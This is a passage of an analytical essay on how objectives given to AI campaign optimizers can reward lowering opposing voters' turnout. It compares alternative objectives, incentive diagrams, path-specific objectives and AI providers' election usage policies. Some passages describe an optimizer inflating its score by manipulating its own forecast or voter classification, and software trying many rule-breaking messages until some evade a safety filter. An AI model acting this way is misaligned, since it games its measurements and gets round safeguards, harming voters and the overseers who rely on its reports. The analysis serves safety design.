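| Total margin in votes | Demobilize 40 | Any |
| Average of the three vote shares | Demobilize 40 | Safe |
| Chance of winning a majority of seats | Demobilize 40 | Tied |

If the standard deviation is fixed at 40 votes in each district, keeping 40 opponents home in the tied district raises the chance of a majority from 55.3% to 85.8%. Keeping them home in the trailing district raises it to 70.1%, and doing so in the safe district has no visible effect. A system that spread its choices evenly across districts under this objective would contradict the prediction that its choices would concentrate in contested districts.

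Two other results would be evidence against the idea that the arithmetic explains how AI systems behave. If a system told to maximize its vote count often chose to lower its opponents' turnout, something other than the objective would be influencing its choices. If its switching point under vote share were the same when leading and trailing, it would probably be treating "share" as another word for margin or for winning. To find out whether wording matters, a tester could state the objective as a formula in half the runs and as a client might put it in the other half, such as "get us the best vote share you can".

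The system might also reject the option of keeping opponents home for every value of x, even when x is 60 and the objective is margin. This would be good news, but the reason would matter. To find it, the researcher could repeat the runs with the description removed, so that the option reads only "own votes unchanged, opposing votes down 60". If the system rejects the described option but picks the bare numbers, it can do the arithmetic and rejected the option because of what the action was. It might then still pick that option in campaign software that gives it only a column of forecasts and has it choose the highest.

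### Proxy goals

Much campaign software will never be given an electoral objective, because votes are secret and arrive too late to learn from. It will instead maximize something it can count, such as clicks or replies. Online advertising already works this way. Advertisers on Facebook choose a goal of awareness, traffic or a particular action such as a donation, according to *Evolution of Digital Advertising Strategies during the 2020 US Presidential Primary* (2020). Facebook then chooses who in the target audience sees the ad. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), this choice serves both the advertiser's goal and Facebook's own goals, such as keeping people on the platform.

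An ad platform's delivery algorithm can considerably change who sees a campaign's ads. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent over $13,000 on political ads to see who Facebook would show them to. With identical targeting and budgets, more than 65% of the registered voters who received ads from Democratic campaigns were Democrats, compared with under 40% for ads from Republican campaigns and 47% for neutral ones. In an audience of conservatives, an ad for Bernie Sanders cost $15.39 per thousand views and one for Donald Trump cost $10.98. The skew did not appear when the researchers targeted political donors.

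Under the cost rule, a higher price for reaching the other side makes both persuasion and demobilization less attractive than mobilization. But Facebook matches an ad to users by its apparent politics, not its purpose, so an ad that attacks a Democrat from the left might seem relevant to Democrats and reach them cheaply. Ali and colleagues compared ads with different content, so their results do not show how switching the declared goal from reach to clicks would change the audience. A researcher could test this by running the same neutral ad under both settings, with the same target audience and budget.

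The exchange rate r is undefined (0/0) for an objective that counts clicks, because neither an extra supporter at the polls nor an opposing voter who stays home adds a click. Such an objective's effect on turnout depends on which messages happen to attract clicks.

The proposed test can include this case by assigning each action a number of clicks and telling the system to maximize clicks. In half the runs, mobilizing 30 supporters would bring 300 clicks and keeping 35 opponents home would bring 200. In the other half, the click numbers would be reversed. A system that follows its stated goal should choose the action that brings 300 clicks, whether its candidate is leading or trailing and whether the district is safe or contested. If its choices change with the forecast, it has probably guessed that the client wants to win and is pursuing an electoral objective that it wasn't given.

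## Writing an objective that does not reward lower opposing turnout

If an AI system pursues whatever number its owners give it, the most direct way to stop it from valuing lower opposing turnout is to give it a different number. This usually lowers the campaign's chance of winning. The running example doesn't show this loss, because demobilizing was never the best way to raise the margin there. The close race does. The candidate leads 505 to 495, and the forecasting error has a fixed standard deviation of 30 votes. Suppose the budget can mobilize 30 supporters, persuade 18 opposing voters or keep 40 of them home. The candidate's chance of winning is then 90.9%, 93.7% or 95.2%. A campaign that maximizes this chance keeps the 40 home. A remedy that makes it persuade instead lowers its chance by 1.5 percentage points, and one that makes it mobilize lowers it by 4.3.

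### Counting only the campaign's own votes

The simplest fix is to maximize A, or A divided by the number of eligible voters. Both set r to 0. In the running example, the optimizer mobilizes 30 supporters and wins by 230 votes, six fewer than if it had persuaded 18 opponents. In the close race, it also mobilizes and gives up 4.3 points by doing so.

The loss comes from undervaluing persuasion. The optimizer chooses persuasion only when it would win over at least as many people as mobilizing would bring out. It also doesn't count the opponents it provokes into voting. If one message brings out 31 supporters and provokes 40 opponents into voting, while another brings out 30 supporters and provokes nobody, the optimizer sends the first. In the close race, that would reduce the candidate's lead to a single vote.

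With several districts, the drawback can be much larger. Suppose the party in the three-district example could mobilize either 30 supporters in the tied district or 31 in the safe one. If it maximized its vote count, it would choose the safe district and its chance of a majority would stay at 55.3%. Choosing the tied district would raise that chance to 79.7%.

The party can fix this by multiplying its own votes in each district by the chance that a vote there decides the majority, but it has to calculate these weights once, in advance. A vote is more likely to be decisive where fewer people vote, so a weight that the software keeps updating will be roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of votes cast. The party's own votes multiplied by 1/N are its vote share, so r goes back to A/B.

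Wolf and Meir consider maximizing a candidate's own vote count the natural goal when raw support matters in itself, for instance because it brings public funding or legitimacy. A party in that position loses little by adopting that goal.

### Adding a bonus for turnout

A campaign can instead keep the margin and add a bonus of λ for every vote cast, whichever side receives it:

U = (A − B) + λ(A + B) = (1 + λ)A − (1 − λ)B

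Dividing the value of one fewer opposing vote by the value of one more own vote gives

r = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

This is Wolf and Meir's objective on a different scale, with r in place of their β. A bonus of ⅓ gives r = ½, and a bonus of 1 gives r = 0, because U is then twice the candidate's own vote.

In the running example, the best action changes from persuading to mobilizing once λ passes 0.2, so a bonus of ⅓ favors mobilizing. Measured in mobilized supporters, persuading 18 people is then worth 18 × 1.5 = 27, keeping 35 opponents home is worth 17.5, and mobilizing 30 supporters is worth 30. A smaller bonus would serve the campaign better in the close race, where any λ between 0.1 and 0.2 makes persuasion the best choice and so gives up only 1.5 points. That range depends on the prices of the three actions, which the person setting λ may not know.

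A bonus below 1 reduces the reward for demobilization but does not remove it. At λ = ⅓, keeping 61 opponents home still scores higher than mobilizing 30 supporters. Above 1, r turns negative and the objective rewards turning out opponents. At λ = 2, bringing out 100 opponents and no supporters would raise the leader's score from 2,200 to 2,300, while mobilizing 30 supporters would raise it to only 2,290.

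The bonus also works badly with other base objectives. If the campaign maximizes vote share plus κ times the turnout rate, r is 0 only when κ equals the candidate's vote share divided by the turnout rate. In the running example, the required κ is 1.2 for the leader and 0.8 for her rival, and it shifts as vote share and turnout change.

If the base objective is the chance of winning, the bonus does least to offset the reward for lowering opposing turnout in close races, where that reward is largest. Let f be the gain in the chance of winning from one more vote of margin, and b the bonus per vote cast. Removing an opposing vote is then worth f − b and adding a supporting vote is worth f + b, so the ratio of the two is r = (f − b)/(f + b). Suppose b is set so that r is ½ when the candidate leads by 30 votes in a race with 1,000 voters and the usual standard deviation of 30. With the same b,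 r is about 0.66 in a tied race and about −0.2 when she leads by 60.

Vote count and the turnout bonus share a limitation that no choice of λ can remove. When an objective depends only on the two vote totals, persuading an opposing voter is worth exactly r more than mobilizing a nonvoter, for small changes. An objective with an r of 0 therefore gives no extra credit for persuasion. To give that credit without also rewarding the campaign when an opposing voter stays home, the objective must depend on why the rival lost the vote.

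### Fixing opposing turnout at a forecast

Let M, P and D be the numbers of people a campaign mobilizes, persuades and demobilizes, and let μ₀ be the margin that a forecaster expects before the campaign does anything. The campaign's actions change the expected margin to μ₀ + M + 2P + D. The third remedy maximizes the chance of winning as if the D absent opponents had voted after all:

chance of winning with opposing turnout fixed = Φ((μ₀ + M + 2P)/σ)

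Here r is 0, but persuading someone is still worth twice as much as mobilizing someone. The forecaster also has to fix σ in advance, or a leading campaign could gain by lowering turnout to reduce the uncertainty. The campaign can also subtract any opponents it provokes into voting, which vote count leaves out.

The table gives the scores for the running example. For the last objective, it shows the margin inside the formula because the chance of winning rounds to 100% in every row.

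| Action | Margin | Own votes | Margin plus ⅓ of turnout | Margin with opposing turnout fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 | 533.3 | 200 |
| Mobilize 30 | 230 | **630** | **573.3** | 230 |
| Persuade 18 | **236** | 618 | 569.3 | **236** |
| Demobilize 35 | 235 | 600 | 556.7 | 200 |

In the close race, the optimizer chooses persuasion, which lowers the campaign's chance of winning by 1.5 points compared with demobilizing opponents. It still favors contested districts. In the three-district example, it persuades 18 voters in the tied district, which gives the campaign an 83.5% chance of a majority, compared with 85.8% if it kept 40 opponents home there. The new objective lowers the campaign's chance of winning only when demobilizing would have been its best option.

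An election result is not enough to calculate M, P and D, because the campaign's vote rises by M + P and its rival's falls by P + D, which gives two equations for three unknowns. If the forecast was 600 to 400 and the result is 618 to 382, for example, then M + P = 18 and P + D = 18.

| Explanation | Mobilized | Persuaded | Demobilized | Margin with opposing turnout fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All persuasion | 0 | 18 | 0 | 236 |
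| A mixture | 9 | 9 | 9 | 227 |
| No persuasion | 18 | 0 | 18 | 218 |

All three explanations fit the result equally well, and all three assume that the original forecast was right.

Surveys can help, but the changes they need to detect are small. Two separate polls of 1,000 voters, one before the campaign and one after, would measure the change in a candidate's support with a standard error of about 2.2 points, and persuading 18 people in 1,000 changes support by only 1.8 points. Experiments can do better. With turnout records and a random control group, as in Acronym's trial, a researcher can estimate how many likely opponents a campaign kept home, but not how many switched sides. Randomizing whole precincts would let the researcher estimate both, since officials publish vote totals for each precinct. Even then, the estimates could be as noisy as Acronym's, in which case an optimizer trained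 on them would mostly learn from chance variation.

Software that plans a campaign from predictions, without learning from results, avoids part of this problem. It still needs a forecast that separates each action's effect on persuasion from its effect on abstention, because a forecast of vote totals alone leaves the same ambiguity.

An optimizer could also manipulate the forecast. Each opponent left out of the forecast raises the score by one vote, so a campaign that kept 35 opponents home in August and received its forecast in September would start with a margin of 235 instead of 200. If the optimizer classifies voters itself, it can add two votes to its score by counting an absent opponent as a convert. Someone else should therefore classify the voters and make the forecast, and should finish the forecast before the campaign begins. These precautions do not protect the next election's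 forecast, because forecasters will rely on past turnout and treat anyone the campaign discouraged as a habitual nonvoter.

### A paper test for incentives

AI safety researchers have studied the general form of this problem, in which a system can raise its score by influencing something its designers want left alone. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses it with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and different kinds of node represent the agent's decision, its objective, and everything else.

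They say an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if it could use X to raise its score. To define this, they imagine that the agent can choose its influence on X separately from its influence on everything else. The incentive exists if that choice would change the expected score under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the objective.

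An analyst can apply the test to a campaign by drawing opposing voters' turnout and their choice of candidate as separate nodes, then tracing the arrows.

| Objective | Path from the campaign's action through opposing turnout to the objective? | r |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count or eligible share | No | 0 |
| Margin in votes | Yes | 1 |
| Share of votes cast | Yes | A/B |
| Margin plus ⅓ of turnout | Yes | ½ |
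| Margin plus all of turnout | Yes, but the effects cancel | 0 |
| Win probability with opposing turnout fixed | No | 0 |

The test takes a few minutes, needs no data, and also works for variables other than opposing turnout. For the share of registered voters, it shows that a campaign cannot raise its score by lowering opposing turnout but can raise it by shrinking the register.

However, the diagram does not show the size or sign of an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. In the table, a bonus of 0.99 leaves almost no reward for demobilizing opponents, but its diagram looks the same as that of a bonus of 0.01. The exchange rate gives both the size and the sign.

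The test also applies to the objective, not to what a particular system is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intentions, which concern its reasons for choosing a policy, from these incentives, which concern whether control over a variable would benefit an optimal policy. In its model, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its objective, but such a path does not prove intent. For example, a margin-maximizing campaign might choose a message purely to persuade opposing voters, and the message might lead some of them to stay home.

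Everitt and colleagues show how to remove a path in a similar case. A system that recommends posts to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing users' opinions so that their clicks are easier to predict. The designer can instead reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original opinions. These predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts on users' opinions, just as a forecast of opposing turnout must exclude the effects of the campaign.

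### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turn this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, and they give a person's political beliefs as one example. Opposing turnout seems to qualify too, since a designer may have no view on how many opponents should vote but still not want the software to try to change that number.

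Their method scores each action by its effects along every path except those that pass through the delicate variable Z:

score of action a = U(a, with Z as it would be under a default action)

If the default is to do nothing, all 400 opponents in the running example turn out, and the scores are again 230, 236 and 200. The fixed-forecast objective is therefore a path-specific objective for a single decision. The general theory adds advice about the default and a clearer account of what can go wrong.

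Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts, such as an ordinary campaign of positive messages. The designer can also write a rule for how turnout usually changes as an election approaches, or hold turnout at its current level. With any of these, the default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.

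In one demonstration of a path-specific objective, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, while the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates each option as if its own actions could not move the person, so it takes the long path and collects 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent uses the short path. A campaign optimizer built this way could likewise respond to a snowstorm that kept opposing voters home, but it would gain nothing by keeping them home itself.

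A system can still cause an effect after its incentive to do so is removed. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained simulated recommendation systems, and the path-specific versions changed users' preferences less than the ordinarily trained ones did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

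The same could easily happen in an election. Suppose one message persuades 18 opponents and disgusts another 30 into staying home, while a second persuades 17 and discourages nobody. A path-specific objective favors the first by two votes in the margin and counts the 30 abstentions neither for nor against it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property they call *stability*, and that stability is hard to prove. Negative advertising gives some reason to doubt stability here, if attacks that win over a rival's supporters also put others off voting.

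Estimating the score is also harder over a long campaign than for a single action. Suppose an early rally raises local enthusiasm. More supporters volunteer, which the objective should count, and some opponents feel outnumbered and stay home, which it should not. An experiment can change whether the rally takes place, but the resulting enthusiasm affects both groups. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects over more than one step. A simulation can, because its designer can switch off one of these effects, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones.

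### Rules on actions

A campaign could also keep its objective and forbid certain ways of pursuing it. Companies that supply AI models already impose such rules on their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, effective November 20, 2026, forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids content or behavior "designed to suppress voter turnout or discourage legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

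OpenAI's rule is broader but leaves "demobilization" undefined. The term might cover only lies about polling places, or also truthful advertisements meant to disappoint a rival's supporters. Anthropic's rule is ambiguous about what "through deception or intimidation" modifies. If it modifies the whole phrase, truthful discouragement is allowed, but if it modifies only the second half, any attempt to suppress turnout is forbidden. The word "designed" is also hard to apply to an optimizer, which may choose a message for its predicted effect on the margin even if nobody designed the message to keep people home.

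OpenAI and Anthropic restrict campaign work differently. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits campaign messaging at scale, chatbots that talk to voters, and the use of its tools to decide which voter or audience should receive which message. These terms would rule out AI text canvassers. But campaigns may use the tools for internal planning, budgeting, and analyzing polls and other data. A program that divides a budget among mobilizing, persuading and discouraging voters could look like ordinary planning to anyone who hadn't read its recommendations. Anthropic is more permissive about campaign content, which *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) includes among legitimate requests.

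Rules depend on enforcement. In 2024, OpenAI said it was banning campaign applications because it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. The Mozilla Foundation then produced personalized campaign advertisements in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Enforcement has probably improved since then. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company acts against attempts to discourage participation and can terminate a user's access. When someone requests an image that may discourage voting, OpenAI's tools produce a cartoon instead of a realistic image, which leaves room for satire.

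Anthropic's tests give some indication of how well models follow such rules. Given 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, Claude Opus 4.7 handled 100% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the figures were 94% and 90%. These tests measure whether a model recognizes harmful requests, and a bare list of forecasts to rank may not look like one.

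A rule can also change without the campaign doing anything. In 2024, Anthropic prohibited its customers from using its models to promote a candidate or solicit votes, but its current policy does not include that blanket ban.

### Winning within rules, or a different goal

The best argument for keeping winning as the goal is that rules are better than the objective at separating honest from dishonest ways of keeping opposing voters home. Threatening a voter and truthfully telling her that her candidate broke a promise may each remove one opposing vote, so an objective with an r of 0 gives no credit for either. A rule can forbid the threat and allow the criticism, which voters may want to hear. A supervisor can also check a message against a rule, whereas only a difficult experiment can show whether the message persuaded people or kept them home.

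Campaigns are also unlikely to accept a goal that makes them lose more often. In the close race, a perfectly enforced ban on demobilizing lowers a campaign's chance of winning by the same 1.5 points as the fixed-forecast objective, but it doesn't require estimating who switched and who stayed home. A law can also impose the ban on both sides, while a campaign that changes its own goal can't be sure its rival will do the same.

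A campaign that keeps victory as its goal must still decide what its software should do when victory looks certain. In *Voter Priming Campaigns*, Shaki, Aumann and Kraus (2025) compare several such goals in a model where candidates spend money to draw attention to issues and voters can abstain. They also consider goals that add vote share as a secondary aim, because a candidate who cares only about winning and has no chance does not care how many votes she gets. With more than two candidates, adding this aim can leave a candidate with no best strategy, because every way of spending her money has a slightly better alternative.

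Adding vote share as a secondary goal also restores the reward for lower opposing turnout. The leader in the running example is practically certain to win, so an optimizer with this secondary goal would keep 35 opponents home to raise her share to 62.2%. If the secondary goal were her own vote count, the optimizer would mobilize 30 supporters instead.

The argument for changing the main goal is that rules leave r at 1 for every method they do not clearly forbid. In the close race, keeping at least 37 opponents home beats persuading 18, so a ban on deception and intimidation changes the optimizer's choice only if no permitted method can keep that many home within the budget. If a truthful but discouraging message can keep 38 home, the optimizer will send it.

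A rule's error rate can also mislead because an optimizer can try many messages. Suppose software tries 50 messages that break a rule, and a filter catches each with a probability of 94%, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in Anthropic's influence-operation test. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one message gets through is about 95%. Real errors are not independent, and a company that noticed 47 forbidden requests would probably close the account. But an optimizer rewarded for lower opposing turnout will keep the messages that pass and use the best of them. Setting r to 0 removes the incentive to search for them.

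Any goal needs rules because of side effects, but the rules work better when the optimizer gains nothing from breaking them. For a text canvasser, counting the campaign's own votes with fixed district weights is probably good enough, since the campaign can calculate the total easily and staff can review the messages. The fixed-forecast objective suits software that divides a whole budget, where undervaluing persuasion would be expensive and the plan already depends on forecasts. However, someone outside the campaign's software must estimate, for every proposed action, how many opponents would switch and how many would stay home.
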